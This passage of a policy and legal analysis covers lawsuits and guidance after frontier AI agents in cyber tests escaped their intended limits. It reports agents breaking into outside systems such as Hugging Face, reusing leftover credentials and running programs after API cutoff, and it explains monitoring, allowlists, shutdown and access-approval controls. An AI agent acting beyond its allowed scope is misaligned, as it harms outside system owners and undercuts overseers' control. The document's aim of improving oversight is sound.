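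The state makes two main legal claims. The first is that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, putting infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The second is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it ran its tests. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

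The complaint, as quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it "lost control" of its agents over 80 times during testing, more than it has disclosed publicly. The attorney general's office also describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents". These may not mean the same thing, since a company can lose control of an agent without the agent breaking into anyone's system, so the figure should not be treated as a count of victims until OpenAI's answers become public.

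OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. That may be true, but it is a weak defence to a claim about OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI also says it has published detailed reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, which is relevant to whether a judge needs to order changes. Separately from the state's allegations, NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

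The case could produce the first ruling on what safeguards a provider owes the public when it tests a model. It will be less relevant to divided control, because OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself. Florida's suit against OpenAI is even less relevant. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for negligence and strict liability, but the product at issue is the ChatGPT chatbot.

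An official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation may end without any accusation of wrongdoing.

An evaluator would face different risks under each of these theories:

| Theory | Could it reach an evaluator? | Main obstacle |
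|---|---|---|
| Hacking statutes | Yes, if its staff knew that an agent was in an outsider's system and let it continue | Proving intent or knowledge |
| Negligence | Yes, particularly if it controlled the network | Losses that are only financial |
| Public nuisance | Possibly | Showing a danger to the public, beyond a few companies |
| Deceptive business practices | Yes, if it misled people about its controls | Finding a misleading statement |
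| EU AI Act | Rarely | No role for evaluators, and the exclusion for testing |

Negligence seems the most promising claim for a victim of Irregular's tests. Deception claims fit a provider better, because providers make many public promises about safety. AISI is part of the UK government, so a US victim suing it would first have to show that the claim falls within an exception to the immunity that US law gives foreign states.

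The reports on California's suit mention no police case over Irregular's or AISI's tests and no lawsuit by a company that those tests harmed. There may be none, since some victims never noticed the break-ins themselves, and a small company may not think a modest loss is worth suing a model provider over. To prove carelessness, the company would also need transcripts and network logs that only the provider and the evaluator hold. A court can order them to hand over these records, but this may take a long time. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

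## Procedures for deciding access before a test begins

Since August 2026, evaluators, model providers and government agencies have been changing how they decide what an agent may access before a test starts. Each test needs people to approve each kind of access, check that the machines match what was approved, and stop the test if necessary. Irregular's tests ran on an open network that both companies believed was closed. AISI's tests relied on an approval for internet access that had been given for earlier, weaker models.

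### AISI's changes of 1 October

After the July incident, the AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI has now made all three by tightening its controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring, and reassessing how it designs its tests and their environments. AISI has also worked on how it makes decisions about risk. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on computer security, supported the work.

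AISI's July alert came as much as three days after the unsanctioned activity began. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting incidents after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight. Live monitoring shortens the delay, but it prevents harm only if the monitor can block an action or quickly reach somebody who can.

The review of test design covers faulty prompts, like the ones AISI used in some of the July runs. Neither monitoring nor network controls would fix such prompts.

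The change to risk decisions may matter most, because AISI had opened the July connection on purpose. If every new model had required a new decision, someone would have had to justify open internet access for Mythos 5 specifically.

AISI describes this work as a first phase and has resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations. The three changes concern settings that AISI controls. It approves the agents' internet access, checks the controls and can end the runs, while the provider decides whether to supply an unfiltered model. Keeping AISI's three roles in one organisation avoids the kind of misunderstanding that Anthropic and Irregular had, but a provider has to take AISI's word for the state of the network unless AISI shares the results of its checks. The NCSC brings outside expertise, but it is part of the same government, and supporting the project does not in itself give it the power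 to refuse a test.

Disabling a model's cyber safeguards and giving it internet access are both risky, and AISI doesn't need to do both in every test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the models on AISI's Zero Energy range had their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI did not give the models internet access in those tests.

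### The US practices of 16 October

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) give more general advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs agencies to use the new term in official communications.

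Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments used to test models. The agencies group the practices into five stages:

| Stage | Main steps | Problem in 2026 that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit access to what the task needs; use an allowlist and a monitored gateway; assess the risk before starting | Irregular's open network |
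| Detect | Define each agent's boundary; monitor the model, harness, machine and network; keep the agent away from the logs | An open connection that nobody noticed for months |
| Respond | Shut down affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials the agent accessed; preserve evidence | Later agents in AISI's test reusing accounts that an earlier one had left |
| Recover | Rebuild from clean copies; confirm that monitors, allowlists and shutdown work before restarting | Restarting on the strength of a repair that nobody has tested |
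| Report | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised; share timelines and transcripts; notify the government | AISI's six-day delay in telling OpenAI |

A gateway is a machine that all of an agent's outside traffic has to pass through, so the organisation can record and block it in one place. On a site such as GitHub, a gateway can permit downloads and refuse uploads, but only if it can read the requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway would have to decrypt it first.

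#### Who the "operator" is

NIST, NSA and CISA address many of their practices to an "operator". In their definition of a control incident, the operator is the party that imposes the limits on an agent's task or keeps the agent under human oversight. The operator also instructs the agent, because an action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The agencies wrote the practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents, so the operator can be the provider, the evaluator or both.

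Anthropic and Irregular shared the role of operator in Irregular's tests. Anthropic supplied the prompt and removed the classifiers, while Irregular ran the network. When two companies share the role, each can read "operators should use a strict allowlist" as the other's job. They could avoid this by naming one company as the operator for each control before the test.

The definition covers what happened in those tests. A control incident can involve breaching implicit limits, so an attack on a stranger's website could qualify even though the prompt set no scope. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness created by human error. An evaluator therefore couldn't exclude an incident merely because one of its engineers had left the connection open.

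The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A run in which the network was open but the agent never used it would arguably count. Irregular's environment probably had many such runs, and a report on any of them could have revealed that the network was open before a model attacked anyone.

#### Approval, checks and shutdown

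An organisation should start or resume a test only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This gives the decision to people who can refuse to run the test, but they may accept the risk because they believe something false. In Irregular's tests, approval from both companies would have helped only if somebody had tested the connection first.

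One risk assessment can cover several runs. Irregular runs thousands of simulations in a few days, so it could hardly assess each one separately. But an assessment should expire when the model or its access changes, so that nobody relies on an outdated one, as AISI did.

The agencies recommend verifying the controls before use by having both people and AI systems attack them. They want AI systems to do this only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems. This limit is sensible because an AI system testing a control may get past it. They also recommend independent outside auditors. After an incident, the organisation should check whether its new controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying what the agent did.

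Shutdown policies should cover failures of the controls and monitors as well as bad behaviour by the agent. If the monitoring fails, the runs should stop even if nobody has seen anything wrong. An evaluator working to a deadline would lose some results under this strict rule, but it is reasonable for an unfiltered hacking agent, because an organisation that cannot see what the agent is doing has no grounds for believing that the agent has stayed in scope.

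#### What voluntary practices can change

The ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. They are nevertheless likely to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, according to the National Law Review commentary. That seems plausible for negligence claims about tests run after the practices were published. A victim could argue that the evaluator ignored a published recommendation to restrict the network, which is harder to excuse than failing to think of that precaution. The practices were published too late for Irregular's victims to make this argument.

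UK policy is also voluntary for now. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with industry to develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, criticises the US practices for addressing the companies running the agents rather than the organisations the agents break into. This is partly unfair, because the agencies recommend notifying victims and giving them timelines and transcripts. But the practices offer system owners little guidance on how to detect someone else's agent.

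The same article points out that the layers to monitor do not include identity, meaning the accounts and tokens an agent uses. This is a better criticism, particularly for ordinary businesses. When an agent uses an old cloud key, the network log may show only a normal connection to a cloud service the company uses every day, while the cloud service's own log could show that an unfamiliar program had started using the key. The agencies recommend limiting access and revoking credentials, but those steps are hard to apply to a key that everyone has forgotten.

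The definition of a control incident also excludes prompt injection, in which outside text steers the agent, because the agencies treat that text as an instruction from an attacker. If hidden text led an agent to attach unreleased code to an email, that would not be a control incident, but it would probably still be an ordinary security incident, with its own reporting rules.

NIST has more work planned. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a workshop with more than 400 participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' duties. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants also said that responders need clear responsibilities across vendors. Until contracts make those duties and responsibilities clear, the term "operator" will remain hard to apply to a test that two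 companies run together.

### What the companies promised

The review of outside testing that OpenAI promised in August covers requests for internet access as well as for lowered safeguards, so it could affect who approves an evaluator's network. AISI controlled the internet connection in its own test, although OpenAI already decided whether to lower safeguards. If evaluators have to ask OpenAI before connecting one of its models to the internet, OpenAI will gain a say over that connection too.

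The August statement lists subjects for review but doesn't yet assign anyone the final decision. OpenAI also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other AI companies to strengthen shared practices. A common standard would help an evaluator such as Irregular, which might otherwise have to follow four providers' different rules on the same equipment.

Irregular planned a white paper on containment and on running hacking tests securely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The two companies know both sides of such a test, so they could describe in detail how a provider and an evaluator should compare their settings. To be more useful than Irregular's August postmortem, the paper would need procedures that other evaluators could carry out and criteria for telling whether those procedures had worked.

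Anthropic has described a more specific check, which is to validate every internet path before a run. A provider that tests the paths itself does not have to rely on the vendor's description of them.

### A provider's veto and an evaluator's independence

A provider has good reasons to want a veto over the tools and connections an evaluator gives its model. The provider knows which safeguards it has removed and may have seen the model misbehave in another evaluator's test. In July, for example, a provider could have refused to lift its filters for any test with an open internet connection.

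People rely on outside evaluators to find what the provider has missed or would prefer not to publicise. A provider that chooses the tools can influence the result, even with honest motives. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 exercises, 20 of which need a real cloud service, and the provider refuses that connection. The model solves 60 of the remaining 80, and the evaluator reports a score of 75%. If all 100 had gone ahead, the score could have been from 60% to 80%. Readers who don't know about the refusal can't work out this range and will accept the 75% as reported.

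Providers already have a more powerful veto because they can withhold the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the US had received the model.

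Governments can also influence access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report from later in September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

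An evaluator may hesitate to dispute a provider's refusal of one tool if it could lose access to the next model. A formal veto over tools would therefore give providers less additional power than it seems to. Vetoing a tool could still damage the results more than withholding a whole model, because it can go unnoticed among the details of a test, whereas a refusal to share a model tends to become public.

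The provider and the evaluator could limit the provider's veto to access that might affect outsiders. The provider could refuse a live connection to a cloud service, but it could not refuse an offline copy of the same service or object to the question the test was meant to answer. It would give its reason in writing, and the evaluator would publish the refusal with the score. This would make pressure on evaluators easier to see, though it would not remove it. The evaluator might need to delay publishing some refusals if explaining them would reveal a weakness that an attacker could use.

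A third party could decide disputed cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related proposal about a US executive order on advanced models. Under that order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for which models need government assessment and decides which models meet it. The Federation argues that this prevents outsiders from catching errors. It recommends federally funded research centres as assessors, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

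The proposal concerns the classification of models, but similar centres could check a test network or rule on a disputed tool. They would add time and cost, which the Federation considers manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This argument is more convincing for a few major evaluations a year than for a vendor with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. The centres would also depend on a government with its own interests, as the dispute over AISI's access showed.

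### Evaluators inside the provider

OpenAI has taken a different approach by bringing evaluators into its own systems. In November it announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
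| METR | Carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards successful behaviour) |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find faults, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers |

Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of a model, and talk to the employees responsible. Apollo Research will also get records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's interventions. An outside evaluator using an API would see almost none of this.

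The arrangement removes the main cause of confusion in Irregular's tests, because one company controls the model, the harness and the network. OpenAI doesn't have to send an unfiltered model's output to somebody else's machines and trust that they are isolated. An evaluator with access to the monitoring systems could also compare the prompt's description of the network with the traffic that leaves it.

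Putting a single company in charge makes responsibility clearer, but it does not guarantee that the network is closed. OpenAI controlled the environment from which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that attack was much larger than anything in Irregular's tests. A mistake in one company's setup can also affect every safeguard at once. The evaluators could check for such mistakes if their work includes the network. The four assignments focus on how models behave and how well OpenAI detects problems, so they do not replace a check of each hacking test before it starts.

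The evaluators also become more dependent on the company they are assessing. OpenAI says that it provides access according to "what each evaluation needs". If OpenAI decides what those needs are, it can narrow an investigation without refusing it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that such access produces useful results. METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic illustrates the difficulty.

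An evaluator that finds an open connection during an assessment may need an OpenAI employee to close it. The right to report a problem is valuable but weaker than the right to stop a run. Embedded evaluators could be allowed to stop runs in a short list of emergencies, such as traffic leaving a network that should be sealed, without gaining control over OpenAI's research in general.

Outside tests will remain useful even if these arrangements work well. An evaluator with its own environment can try methods the provider has not thought of, as AISI did with its simulated supply-chain attacks. The two organisations still need a way to agree on access for such tests.

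### An example access record

The following record is hypothetical. A provider wants an evaluator to test an unreleased model for 48 hours in a simulated company network. The classifiers will be off, so they agree that the network must be sealed. The evaluator supplies the environment and the provider runs the harness.

| Setting | What they agree | Who requests it | Who approves it | Who verifies it |
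|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to the internet; software comes from a local copy | Evaluator's test designer | Evaluator's security head and provider's safety lead | Provider's engineer, by trying outside addresses from the agent's machine and every target |
| Credentials | Three accounts made for the test, which expire after 48 hours | Evaluator's test designer | Evaluator's security head | Evaluator's engineer from another team, by searching the environment for other working keys |
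| Classifiers | Off for one named version of the model | Evaluator's research lead | Provider's safety lead, after the network check passes | Provider's engineer, by confirming the setting and the model version |
| Monitoring | An alarm for any attempt to reach a public address; a person on duty throughout | Provider's safety lead | Evaluator's security head | Provider's engineer, by setting off the alarm and timing the response |
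| Stop authority | Either organisation's duty officer can end every run alone | Evaluator's research lead | Senior leaders of both organisations | Both duty officers, by stopping a practice run |

The person who requests a setting never verifies it, because any mistaken belief behind the request would probably also mislead them when checking it. The provider turns off the classifiers only after the network check passes, so a mistake in the network setup delays the test rather than endangering anyone.

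Both organisations sign the complete record. If either changes the network, the credentials or the model version, the approval for turning off the classifiers lapses. If the evaluator asked for internet access after 20 hours to download a missing tool, it would have to pause the runs, and the provider would have to decide whether it still wanted the classifiers off. Adding the tool to the local copy would usually be easier. In July, a rule like this would have required somebody to consider the open connection and the disabled classifiers together.

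The duty officers need to stop both the model and any programs the agent has started. If the provider cuts off the API, the agent can't choose further actions, but a program it has already started on the evaluator's machine may keep running and could continue an attack. The evaluator must therefore also shut down the machines and cancel the credentials. The practice run should include all three steps.

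To limit delay, the people involved would approve each configuration once, not each simulation, and software could repeat the connection check at the start of every run. For 3,000 simulations, a ten-second check would add a little over eight hours of machine time, spread across many machines. Changing a scenario's text would require a new approval only if it also changed the agent's access. The engineer will sometimes miss a stray key, so the record also requires an alarm on the network.

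The provider and the evaluator can't approve everything themselves. If an exercise needs a real cloud service, the record needs another row in which the service's owner approves the planned actions and names somebody who can withdraw that approval. The network row would then allow a connection to that service only. If the owner refuses, the test has to use a simulation, even if the provider and the evaluator both want to use the real service.
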